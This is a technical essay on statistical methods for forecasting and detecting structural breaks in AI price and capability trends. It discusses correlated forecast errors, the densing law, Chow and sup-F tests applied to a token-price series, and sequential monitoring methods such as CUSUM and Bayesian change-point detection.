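Forecast periods often overlap. If an analyst issues a one-year forecast every six months, each forecast shares half of its future shocks with the next. The specimen registration's forecasts for 2027 and 2028 start from the same price and use the same estimated trend. Under the random-walk model, their errors have a correlation of 0.79, so a miss in 2027 makes another in 2028 much more likely.

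Prices of different capabilities also move together. A new generation of chips can lower the cost of running every model, and one cheap release can set the lowest price for several capabilities on the same day. Lafond and colleagues removed near-duplicate technologies from their data to limit this kind of correlation, but someone who studies only AI can't do much to diversify their sample.

Developers also build new models from old ones. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A distilled model that took little compute to train isn't an independent sign of progress, because it depends on the earlier, larger model.

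Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a way to detect such relationships between models from their answers alone. Li asked models 400 questions about obscure facts and checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models that share the same weights typically did so 30% to 55% of the time. For models from different companies, the median was zero. DeepSeek's V3 and V3.1 matched on 23% of the questions both got wrong, which suggests that one was developed from the other. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched models from four other companies on 36% to 50%, which Li thinks may reflect heavy training on other models' outputs.

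Many of these comparisons rest on only a few dozen shared errors, so they are suggestive at best. Some successive models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, matched on less than 10% of shared errors and appear to come from separate training runs. But separate runs can still use the same chips and published methods, so a low match doesn't make the models independent tests of a cost trend.

The table shows how correlation affects the count of misses in five 90% intervals.

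| Situation | Two or more misses | Three or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| Good intervals, independent errors | 8% | 0.9% |
| Good intervals, each pair of errors correlated at 0.5 | 11% | 4% |
| Good intervals, identical errors | 10% | 10% |
| Intervals that contain the price half the time, independent errors | 81% | 50% |

If errors have a correlation of 0.5, three misses happen by chance almost five times as often as they would with independent errors. Five outcomes with this correlation give as much information about the average error as 1.7 independent ones. Adding more models hardly helps, since even a hundred would give slightly less information than two independent ones.

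### Scher's 20-fold forecast

Few published forecasts of AI costs include bounds that can be tested. One exception appears in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, a researcher there, expected the training compute needed for a given capability to fall about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

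Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks. For each of several threshold scores, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed to reach the threshold fell 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds Scher trusted most showed a fall of about 60-fold a year.

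The general forecast doesn't specify a capability or a rule for combining the results at different thresholds. These omissions matter because Scher's own lines ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The post appeared on 24 December 2025, so "the next year" runs until late December 2026.

Scher also made a more precise version of the forecast, predicting how little compute a model would need to reach 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who had criticized the method, replied with a rival forecast of the compute needed.

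| | Central forecast (operations) | 80% interval (operations) | Implied fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold (2 to 200) |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13-fold (4 to 63) |

Shah first argued that the results depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. In his view, their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. Scher reran the analysis without those two models. The weighted average dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that his original claim was wrong but still considered the drop significant.

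Shah's other main complaint was that a method producing such wildly different rates can't be reliable. This seems right about the individual lines, many of which rest on only a few models. Epoch AI says much the same about estimates of this kind. Scher answered that even the lower results were mostly above Scher's previous belief of a threefold yearly fall. That supports a rate faster than threefold, but gives little support to 20-fold in particular.

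They also disagreed about how well the number measures real progress. Shah expected it to overstate progress, because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks and to use long reasoning. Reasoning raises a score by using more compute each time someone uses the model, and training compute doesn't include this. Scher accepted the point about benchmarks but was less worried about reasoning, because the cost of a single task is usually small. Still, Shah agreed that threefold was too low, and the two forecasts ended up close together.

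Shah's and Scher's intervals differ more than their central forecasts. Shah's interval is narrower, so it gets the better interval score if the fall is between about 3-fold and 76-fold. Outside that range, Shah's penalty for missing outweighs the advantage of a narrower interval, and Scher's scores better.

The deadline for the precise version of Scher's forecast has passed, but nobody appears to have published the figures needed to score it. The main obstacle is that the index changed, and Scher didn't say which version counted. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the best models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version, so a score of 65 means something quite different on the new scale. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of the tests, removed one and changed the weights. Its *Intelligence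 Benchmarking Methodology* has since reached version 5.0.1.

A single error in a compute estimate can also decide the result, because the forecast concerns the lowest estimate for any model that passes. Errors in the estimates for a couple of models pushed the rate in an early version of Scher's analysis to about 200-fold a year. Rounding can matter too. Scher excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the group scoring at least 50 because its raw score was 49.9, although the index's website showed 50.

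Some recent evidence is relevant to the forecast but doesn't settle it. Willison (2026) reports that Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a network), scored 52 on the index in August, one point behind models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If all the parameters are active for every token, Qwen 3.8 27B would be inside Scher's interval only if it had trained on fewer than about 12 trillion tokens. The older Qwen2.5 models trained on 18 trillion. If the newer model trained on the same number, it used 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, a fall of only 1.3-fold. Even that wouldn't make the forecast wrong, because a score of 52 on the harder scale is probably well above 65 on the old one, so a weaker model trained with less compute may also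 have passed the threshold.

The best available test would be to run the ten original benchmarks on small models released before the deadline and estimate those models' training compute. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear change in the slope of the public records for training two small systems to a fixed result. This is some evidence against a sudden acceleration, but it can't distinguish Scher's forecast from Shah's.

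### The densing law

The "densing law" is an older claim about the same kind of progress, but it counts parameters instead of training compute. In its best-known form, the claim is that the number of parameters needed for a given performance halves about every 3.5 months. Models with fewer parameters usually cost less to run, so it also matters for prices.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, began by training six small reference models, with between 5 million and 800 million parameters. They fitted one curve relating the models' errors to their size and training data, and another relating errors to benchmark scores. By working backward from a score, they could estimate how large a reference model would have to be to match it, assuming it trained on a trillion tokens. They then defined:

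capability density = size of the matching reference model / actual size

A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Xiao and colleagues calculated this for 29 open models released since February 2023, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They fitted a line to the models with the highest density so far:

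ln(highest density) = A · t + B

With t in days, A was about 0.0073, so density doubled about every 95 days. Their headline figure was 3.3 months. The line explained 91% of the variation, but this is less impressive than it sounds because a record can only go up. They also warned that some models might have seen the test questions in training. They gave no prediction interval, so no later model could clearly refute the law.

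The team published a later estimate in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the estimate covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. That is about 11-fold growth a year, compared with 12-fold for the original headline figure.

The later period includes the whole of the original one, so much of the same data shaped both estimates, and their close agreement isn't a true out-of-sample test. The overlap can hide a slowdown. If the original data ended around September 2024, density doubled about 5.6 times in the first period and 7.4 times in the longer one, so the doubling time in the newer months would be roughly four months. This is only a rough calculation from the fitted rates, but it shows why the new data should be scored separately. A proper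 test would keep the 2024 line unchanged, add a prediction interval and compare the densities of later models with it.

Li used newer data but tested a different kind of performance. Li measured how well 100 open models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, could recall obscure facts, and fitted:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · log₁₀(parameters) + β₂ · months

If the densing law held for factual recall, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The estimated rise was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.04 to 0.33, so the law clearly fails here. Li's explanation is that better training can make reasoning more efficient, but each unrelated fact still takes up space in the network.

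Part of the flat trend could come from refusals rather than a lack of knowledge, since Li counts a refusal as a wrong answer and some newer models refuse more often. Li also fits a trend to the average model, while the densing law describes the best model for its size. Neither difference seems likely to explain a gap this large on its own.

The result limits the law's scope but doesn't refute it for the tests that Xiao and colleagues used. In Li's data, scores for models of a fixed size did rise, by about 2 points a month on the reasoning test GPQA Diamond and 0.6 on the general knowledge test MMLU. This supports the law's claim that models of a given size improve over time, but doesn't confirm the rate. To calculate a doubling time, an analyst would also need to know how much scores on the same test rise with model size.

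The choice of starting model also affects the measured rate of progress. In the August results that Willison reports, the largest model had 1.7 trillion parameters, 63 times as many as Qwen 3.8 27B. At 3.5 months per halving, that difference equals about 21 months of progress, yet both models were available in the same month. Starting from an unusually large model can therefore make progress look very fast even when there has been none, which is the problem Shah saw in starting from Grok 3.

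### Beating a simple rival

A forecast can be useless even if new observations fall within its bounds. Scher argued that the old estimate of a threefold yearly fall was too low, but a threefold fall would be well within Scher's own interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. An analyst has to compare the new forecast with the old one to find out whether it was an improvement. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between the old estimate of 3 and Scher's central forecast of 20 is about 7.7. A larger fall would favor Scher's forecast, and a smaller one would favor the old estimate.

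In the invented price example, the registered rival forecast was 67 cents. If the actual price is 50 cents, the rival's log error is −0.29, compared with 0.92 for the random-walk forecast.

The log score shows how much this should change an analyst's mind. If the rival has a distribution of the same shape and width, its score is 0.84, compared with 1.44 for the random-walk forecast. The difference of 0.60 means the rival assigned the outcome about 1.8 times as much density. An analyst who had considered the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now favor the rival by 1.8 to 1. Five independent results like this would raise the odds to about 20 to 1, but five prices that all fell because of the same new chip would raise them far less.

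## Testing a past cost series for a break

The forecasts so far assume that prices fell at one steady rate throughout the record. If prices fell slowly until 2024 and quickly afterwards, a single line fitted to all of them gives a rate that is too fast for the first period and too slow for the second. Economists call such a lasting change a structural break and have several tests for it. A 2026 study applied the oldest of these tests to AI prices.

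### One line or two

The economist Gregory Chow published the basic test in 1960. It compares one trend line with two:

1. Fit one line to the logarithms of all the prices and add up the squared errors. Call the total S₁.
2. Split the series at the suspected break, fit a separate line to each part and add up the squared errors again. Call this total S₂.
3. Calculate

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / k] / [S₂ / (n − 2k)]

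Here n is the number of prices and k = 2 is the number of coefficients in each line (a level and a slope). Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so F measures how large the improvement is compared with the remaining noise.

The p-value is the chance of an F at least this large if there was no break. When k = 2, it has a simple form:

p = (S₂ / S₁)^((n − 4)/2)

The second line has to remove 95% of the squared error to reach p = 0.05 when there are six prices, but only about 10% when there are 60.

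This p-value is valid only if the errors are independent and have equal variance, and if the analyst chose the date without looking at the prices. For example, the analyst might decide in advance to test the month when a major competitor entered the market.

### Searching for the date

Analysts often don't know when a break happened, so they calculate F at every possible date and keep the largest value. Testing many dates makes a large F more likely to occur by chance. An analyst who searches this way but uses the ordinary 5% threshold will find a break in roughly a third of series that have none.

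The Quandt-Andrews test, or sup-F test, corrects for the search by using a higher threshold. The analyst first excludes dates near either end, because a line can fit a few points closely by chance. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends leaving out 15% of the sample at each end. The table gives the thresholds for two coefficients. The first row is for 60 observations, and the others are large-sample values.

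| Method | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date fixed in advance | 2.40 | 3.16 | 5.01 |
| Search, 20% trimmed from each end | 4.77 | 5.63 | 7.55 |
| Search, 15% trimmed | 5.00 | 5.86 | 7.78 |
| Search, 5% trimmed | 5.54 | 6.40 | 8.29 |
| Search, 5% trimmed, adjusted for a time trend | 6.05 | 6.85 | 8.75 |

The three unadjusted search rows come from *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003), and the last row comes from *Testing for Multiple Structural Changes with Non-Homogeneous Regressors* (Kurozumi, 2014). The values in both papers have to be divided by two before they can be compared with F.

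The adjustment in the last row matters for cost forecasts. Andrews's values are valid only if the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout the sample. Time doesn't, because it always increases, so a test for a break in a time trend needs a higher threshold.

### Did token prices break in May 2024?

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a March 2026 study by Mingdeng Du, searched for a break in 60 token prices from June 2020 to March 2026. Du calculated F at each candidate date, chose the date with the highest value and reported a break on 1 May 2024, with F = 5.74 and p = 0.005. Sixteen of the prices came before the break and 44 after it.

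F implies that the second line removed about 17% of the squared error. Raising the remaining 0.83 to the power of 28 gives 0.0054, so Du's p-value is the one for a break date fixed in advance. The same is true of the p-value for a second break that Du reports, in July 2024 (F = 5.29, p = 0.008).

With the sup-F thresholds and 15% trimming, the May result is significant at the 10% level but narrowly misses the 5% level. Its p-value is about 0.055, ten times the reported value. It would be significant at the 5% level with 20% trimming, but Du does not report how much of the sample the search left out.

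Adjusting for the time trend weakens the result further. With 5% trimming, the result falls below even the 10% threshold. If the adjustment is about as large with 15% trimming as with 5%, the 5% threshold would be about 6.3 and the 10% threshold about 5.5, so the result would again fall between them.

Small samples can also make the sup-F test find breaks too often. Hansen tested a forecasting equation for a break using quarterly data on US economic output from 1960 to 2011, and the standard table gave p = 0.008. Hansen then simulated many series without a break, using the same explanatory variables and similar noise, and ran the full search on each, which gave a p-value of 0.106. Hansen's equation had seven coefficients and Du's has two, so the correction for Du might be smaller, but Du also had far fewer observations.

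The evidence for a break in May in particular is very weak. If the errors are normally distributed, the prices are only about 1.5 times as probable under a May break as under a July one. Epoch AI reported that its capability index began rising faster in April 2024, but the index does not include prices.

Du describes the break as the start of an accelerated decline, but doesn't report the slopes before and after it. Du's index of model quality per dollar rose 4.1-fold between the first and last quarters of 2024, but only 3.5% over the following year, which looks more like one large price drop than a lasting acceleration.

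The remaining evidence that a single line doesn't fit these 60 prices well is modest. It isn't significant at the usual 5% level under the most common choice of trimming, and it doesn't establish that prices began to fall faster.

### Changes in the product mix

Even a statistically strong break in Du's series could be hard to interpret, because the series combines different products. Du compiled 62 prices from seven vendors, including 22 from OpenAI, 14 from Anthropic and five from DeepSeek. They cover both reasoning models and ordinary ones. In the third quarter of 2024, the reasoning model in Du's comparison cost $15 per million input tokens, while the other models averaged $0.18.

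A pooled series can break even if no product changes in price. Suppose large models always cost $10 and small ones always cost 20 cents. If small models grow from a tenth of releases to half, the average log price falls by 1.56, equivalent to a 79% price drop. A Chow test could easily identify this as a break, even though neither price changed.

Models already on sale moved Zhu's capability-adjusted index by no more than 0.2% in each of its three largest monthly movements. GPT-5 nano alone accounts for about 43% of the drop in September 2025. These drops reflect cheaper capability, but an analyst using a pooled series without a quality adjustment can't distinguish them from a shift towards weaker models. The analyst could partly address this by giving each vendor and product type its own price level in the regression, then checking whether the break remains.

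Du's tiers do not solve the problem either. Du divides models partly by price, with economy models below $0.50 per million input tokens, mid-tier models between $0.50 and $5, and flagship models above $5. The fitted price halves every 1.10 years in the economy tier, 1.55 years in the mid tier and 3.59 years in the flagship tier. The flagship curve explains only 3% of the variation, and Du concludes that flagship prices don't follow an exponential decline.

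The tier boundaries could produce slow declines by themselves. Suppose two flagship models cost $6 and $12, and the cheaper one's price falls to $4. It moves to the mid tier, and the typical flagship price (the geometric mean) rises from about $8.50 to $12, even though neither model became more expensive. If the price limits were strictly applied, the typical mid-tier price could not fall more than tenfold, however long the series was.

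Du doesn't apply the tier limits strictly. The mid tier's record starts in June 2020, when GPT-3 cost $60, and Du illustrates the tier with the drop from GPT-4 at $30 to GPT-4.1 at $2. In that example, the price halved about every six months, three times as fast as the tier's fitted rate. The tiers are therefore a poor guide to how quickly the price of any particular capability fell. They don't affect the break test, though, because Du ran it on all the prices together.

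### More than one break

Prices could fall slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A test for a single break may miss this pattern, because the first and last periods have similar slopes. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, review a method by Bai and Perron that finds several breaks together:

1. Set a minimum length for each segment, such as 15% of the series.
2. Fit a line to every permitted segment and save its squared error.
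3. For each possible end date, find the best way to divide the data up to that date into two segments.
4. Build the best three-segment division by adding one segment to the saved two-segment divisions, and continue in the same way for more breaks.

This approach is fast because it reuses the saved errors. A series of 60 prices has at most 1,830 segments, but about five million possible combinations of five break dates.

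Adding another break to the model can only reduce the squared error, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. Casini and Perron recommend beginning with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a set limit, usually five. If it finds a break, the analyst then tests whether each additional one improves the fit enough. Testing one break against none first can end the search too early. The analyst should also estimate all the break dates together, since finding them one at a time can fail when the series has a linear trend.

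The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a simpler way to choose the number of breaks. For a model with total squared error S and q fitted quantities,

BIC = n · ln(S/n) + q · ln(n)

The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises as the model becomes more complex. The analyst calculates BIC for models with no breaks, one break, two breaks and so on, and chooses the number of breaks that gives the lowest BIC.

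For Du's series, adding the May 2024 break lowers the first term of BIC by 11.2. The two extra coefficients raise the second term, the penalty, by 8.2, so BIC is 3.0 lower with the break. But Du also chose the break date from the data. If the date is counted as a third fitted quantity, the penalty rises by 12.3 instead, and BIC is 1.1 lower without the break. Counting the date is the better choice, but neither margin is large.

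Casini and Perron report that, in simulations, sequential tests were more accurate than information criteria at selecting the number of breaks. BIC, one such criterion, also treats every observation as new information, so it can select too many breaks if errors persist from one period to the next.

### False breaks in random walks

Lasting shocks are a much bigger problem for these tests. The ordinary Chow test assumes that deviations from the trend are temporary, but they last in the random walk behind Farmer and Lafond's error formula.

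A random walk can stay above a fitted line for years and then below it for years. A second line can follow these wanderings, so it improves the fit even if the drift never changed. In a long random walk with no break, splitting the series in the middle halves the expected squared error. For 60 observations, halving the error gives

F = [(2 − 1) / 2] × 56 = 28

This is almost five times the 5% sup-F threshold, even without a search for the best date. More data makes the problem worse, because the second line still removes a similar share of the error while F grows with the number of observations. *Spurious Break* (Nunes, Kuan and Newbold, 1995) shows that an analyst who estimates a break date in such a series can wrongly find one near the middle.

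Du's F is much smaller than 28, probably because most of the scatter comes from differences between products. The danger is greater for a series that tracks the lowest price of one capability, because each record starts from the previous one.

Economists have argued about the same problem in data on national output, employment and prices. In the 1980s, many believed most of these series were random walks. In 1989, Perron argued that most were better described as temporary fluctuations around a trend that had broken once, at the 1929 crash or the 1973 oil shock. He showed that analysts who ignored the break could mistake such a series for a random walk.

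Perron had treated the two dates as known in advance. Critics replied that economists had picked the dates because they already knew what had happened to the economy. Zivot and Andrews (1992) estimated the date from the data and found weaker evidence against random walks in many of the same series. *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* also treated the date as unknown, and compared several countries to see whether their trends had changed at the same time.

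The analyst therefore needs to know whether the noise is temporary to test for a break, but needs to know about breaks to test the noise. Kejriwal and Perron, in *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend*, describe a way around this circular problem, which Perron and Yabu developed. It models the deviation from the trend as

deviation(t) = α · deviation(t−1) + new shock

If α is 0, a shock disappears by the next period, and if α is 1, it lasts forever. The analyst estimates α, rounds the estimate to 1 if it is close enough, and subtracts α times the previous observation from each observation. This removes most of the persistence before the test, so the threshold is nearly the same for temporary and lasting shocks. For example, when testing for a second break in level and slope with 15% trimming, the 5% thresholds for the test statistic are 3.63 and 3.66.

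If the analyst is confident that the price follows a random walk, a simpler option is to compare the average change in the log price before and after the suspected break.

### Level breaks and slope breaks

A break can change the price level, the rate of decline or both. A level break shifts the price once and leaves the later rate unchanged. A slope break changes the rate, so its effect grows every year. The table continues the invented example of a capability that costs $1 today and whose price has fallen by a factor of five each year.

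| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 20 cents | 4 cents | 0.8 cents |
| Level break (price halves once) | 10 cents | 2 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Slope break (tenfold fall each year) | 10 cents | 1 cent | 0.1 cents |

The two breaks give the same price after one year but differ fourfold after three. The Chow test allows both the level and the slope to change, so a large F doesn't show which of them did. To test for a slope break alone, the analyst can require the two lines to meet at the break:

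log price = a + b · t + c · (time since the break)

The last term is zero before the break, and c is the change in slope. Adding another coefficient that applies only after the break lets the level jump too.

In a random walk, a level break looks the same as one unusually large shock. Kejriwal and Perron note that an analyst could not reliably count level breaks of a fixed size in such a series, even with unlimited data. A random-walk model can therefore account for a sudden price cut without a break, but a lasting change in the rate of decline would require a new forecast.

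A change in the data source can also create a level break. For example, Zhu's switch to live price pages in August 2026 could have looked like a fall in prices in a break test.

### Why short series miss real breaks

Failing to find a break is weak evidence of a steady trend if the series is short. In the earlier half-yearly example, the standard deviation of the changes in log price was 0.5. Suppose the yearly fall sped up from fivefold to tenfold, and the analyst knows when this happened. To have an 80% chance of detecting the break at the 5% level, the analyst would need about 33 half-yearly changes on each side of it, or 33 years of data. If the fall sped up from fivefold to 25-fold, about seven changes on each side would be enough.

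Searching for the break date raises the test's threshold, which makes a break harder to detect. Trimming also excludes the most recent dates as candidates, but breaks at those dates matter most to a forecaster and need different tests.

Casini and Perron explain that analysts can estimate a shared break date much more precisely from several series than from one, so studying several capabilities together can help. The gain would be smaller for AI prices, because their errors are correlated across capabilities.

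### What to report

A credible report of a break in AI costs should include:

- The products and vendors in the series before and after the break, and whether the result holds when the mix stays the same.
- How the analyst chose the date, including every date tried, the trimming and the largest number of breaks allowed.
- A p-value that accounts for the search and the time trend, preferably from simulations with a sample of the same size.
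- The result under both temporary and lasting shocks.
- The level and slope before and after the break, with an interval for each change. An F value alone doesn't show whether prices sped up or slowed down.
- An interval for the break date, ideally from more than one method. In Hansen's example of US output, the best estimate was late 1980. One 90% interval ran from 1979 to 1982, while another ran from 1981 to 2011 and didn't even include the best estimate.
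- The result after removing the most influential prices, especially if only a few come before or after the break.

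## Detecting a break while new models are still arriving

The tests in the previous section apply to a finished series. Detecting a break is harder while new models are still arriving. Each new model gives the forecaster another chance to declare a break by mistake, but waiting for certainty could mean relying on a bad forecast for years.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level wrongly finds a break in 5% of stable series, but only if the analyst runs it once. If the analyst repeats it after every release and announces a break at the first positive result, the risk of a false alarm grows with each test. It grows more slowly than it would with independent tests because the tests share most of their data. The figures below are for a simple test of an average on evenly spaced data.

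| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

Repeating a test enough times makes a false alarm certain. In Epoch AI's data, 13 reasoning models set a record on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026. An analyst who ran such a test after each record would have had about a one in five chance of a false alarm. The sup-F threshold corrects for searching many dates in one dataset, but not for repeating the search as new data arrive.

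### Adding up forecast errors

Sequential methods allow for repeated checks from the start. One of the best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which factories have used since the 1950s to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. For a price forecast, it works like this:

1. Forecast the next change in the log price.
2. When the price arrives, subtract the forecast fall from the actual fall and divide by the standard deviation. Call the result z. It is positive if the price fell faster than forecast.
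3. Update a running total: S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k).
4. Raise an alarm if S exceeds a threshold h.

The allowance k stops small errors from building up. A good choice for k is half the size of the shift the analyst wants to detect. The total can't go below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't hide a later break. To detect a slowdown, the analyst keeps a second total with the signs reversed.

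In the invented series from earlier sections, the log price falls by 0.805 every half-year, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose k is 0.5 and the next four half-years go as follows:

| Half-year | Fall in price | z | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | −0.22 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.5-fold | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 3-fold | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 4-fold | 1.16 | 1.15 |

None of these falls would be surprising alone, but with a threshold of 1 the CUSUM raises an alarm after the fourth. A threshold of 2 would require more evidence, and the next table shows approximately how much this would delay detection if errors are normal and independent.

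| Threshold h | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay if the yearly fall speeds up from 5-fold to 10-fold | Average delay if it speeds up from 5-fold to 25-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 years | 1.8 years | 0.8 years |
| 2 | 20 years | 3.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 3 | 59 years | 5.4 years | 1.7 years |

None of these options is good for detecting a doubling of the yearly factor. Checking the price every week would barely help, because in a random walk the evidence about the trend depends on how much time passes, not on how often the price is checked.

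The table also assumes that the analyst knows the old trend exactly. An estimate from only six past changes could easily be off by one standard error, or 0.41 standard deviations of a half-yearly change. If the analyst underestimates the rate of fall by that much, about two-thirds of the later errors are positive instead of half, and the average time to a false alarm at a threshold of 2 drops from 20 years to about 6.

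### A boundary that widens

In a 1996 paper called *Monitoring Structural Change*, the economists Chu, Stinchcombe and White dealt with both the estimated trend and the endless checking. Their method starts with m past observations from a period when the trend was stable. In one version, the analyst forecasts each observation from all the earlier ones, divides the error by its expected standard deviation and adds it to a running total. The total begins with the errors in the historical period. Once monitoring starts, the analyst announces a break if the total, ignoring its sign, exceeds

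√(n · (7.78 + ln(n/m)))

where n counts all observations so far, old and new. The boundary widens just fast enough to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at about 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. Replacing 7.78 with 6.25 gives a 10% chance.

That guarantee makes detection much slower. If the historical errors in the example cancel out, the four new ones bring the total to about 2.4, well below the boundary of 9.1 after ten observations. Breaks that come late in the monitoring period are especially hard to detect, because the boundary has already widened. The 5% figure comes from large-sample theory, so it is only a rough guide with six past changes. If the trend broke during the historical period, the calculation starts from the wrong baseline.

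### Updating the probability of a break

Bayesian online change-point detection, which Adams and MacKay described in 2007, gives a probability instead of an alarm. It keeps a list of every possible time since the last break and updates the list with each observation:

1. Choose the chance of a break in any one period, called the hazard.
2. For each possible time since the last break, calculate how likely the new observation was, using only the data since that break.
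3. Multiply each entry's old probability by that likelihood, then split the result between "no new break" and "a break just happened" according to the hazard. (For a new break, the likelihood comes from a prior range of possible trends.)
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose the hazard of a break is 5% per half-year. The analyst thinks the price after a break could plausibly fall anywhere from not at all to 25-fold a year. If the price falls sevenfold in half a year, the probability that the trend has broken rises from 5% to about 15%. A second sevenfold fall raises it to about 65%.

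The probability of a break depends heavily on the assumed hazard. At 1% per half-year instead of 5%, the same two falls give a probability of only 26%. AI prices have too short a history to show which hazard is closer to the true rate, so the forecaster should register the hazard in advance and publish the result for more than one value.

These methods, like the Chow test, cannot distinguish a change in the trend from a change in the mix of what is being measured. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from the revenue of frontier AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

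### Why the evidence is about capability

The best-documented attempts to detect a break in AI trends measure capability rather than cost. They matter for cost because faster gains in capability change what a given price buys. Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, which came out in November. A series of token prices would show a 20% fall but would not reflect that the newer model is far more capable.

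Faster progress at the frontier can also bring forward the date when a cheaper model matches an expensive one. Claude Opus 5 came out about six weeks after Fable 5 and scored 159 on the ECI, compared with 161 for Fable 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* puts Opus 5's cost on a standard set of tests at $2.03 per task, 26% less than Fable 5's $2.75.

### Ho and colleagues' simulated doubling

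*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and colleagues published in November 2025, tested how quickly an analyst could notice that AI progress had doubled in speed. Nobody knows the true capability of real models, so the experiment used simulated ones. Their capability rose at a constant rate until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then twice as fast. Benchmark difficulty kept rising at its original rate.

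A typical setup had 30 benchmarks and 600 models over ten years. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues discarded scores below 5% or above 95%. They estimated capability from the remaining scores alone, fitted a line with one bend to the record-setting models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was a large enough multiple of the slope before it.

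With moderate noise, this method detected a doubling within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

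Detection takes months here but years in the price example partly because the simulated noise is temporary. If the noise persisted, as in a random walk, detection would take much longer.

The method's main drawback is false alarms. When nothing had changed, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations that need more investigation, and suggest that proper sequential tests might do better.

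A false-alarm rate that high makes an alarm weak evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has really accelerated, and the method would detect a real acceleration 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 such situations:

- 200 are real accelerations, and the method detects 180 of them.
- 800 are not, but the method raises an alarm in 304 of them.

Only 180 of the 484 alarms are real, so an alarm raises the probability of a break from 20% to about 37%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers the probability to about 4%. At the best false-alarm rate in the simulations, 14%, an alarm would raise the probability to 62%. Reaching 80% would require a false-alarm rate below about 6%.

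On real data, the method found a bend in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 capability units a year to 0.689, an increase of 1.95 times that fell just short of the twofold threshold. When an analyst sets the threshold at the size of the break they are looking for, noise will put the estimate below it about half the time. The analysis used data from well after April 2024, so it doesn't show how soon anyone could have detected the bend.

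Other measures also suggest that progress sped up in 2024, but they differ on how much. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an earlier finding that the time horizon's doubling time had fallen from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold acceleration. *metr time horizons now 10x year* puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, which means the logarithmic growth rate rose about 2.1-fold. This estimate uses METR's revised test suite, and Costa's audit suggests that the revision itself widens the measured differences between models.

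### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested how well eight curves predict results that weren't used to fit them. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. One allowed a single bend if that improved the BIC, and another fitted separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models.

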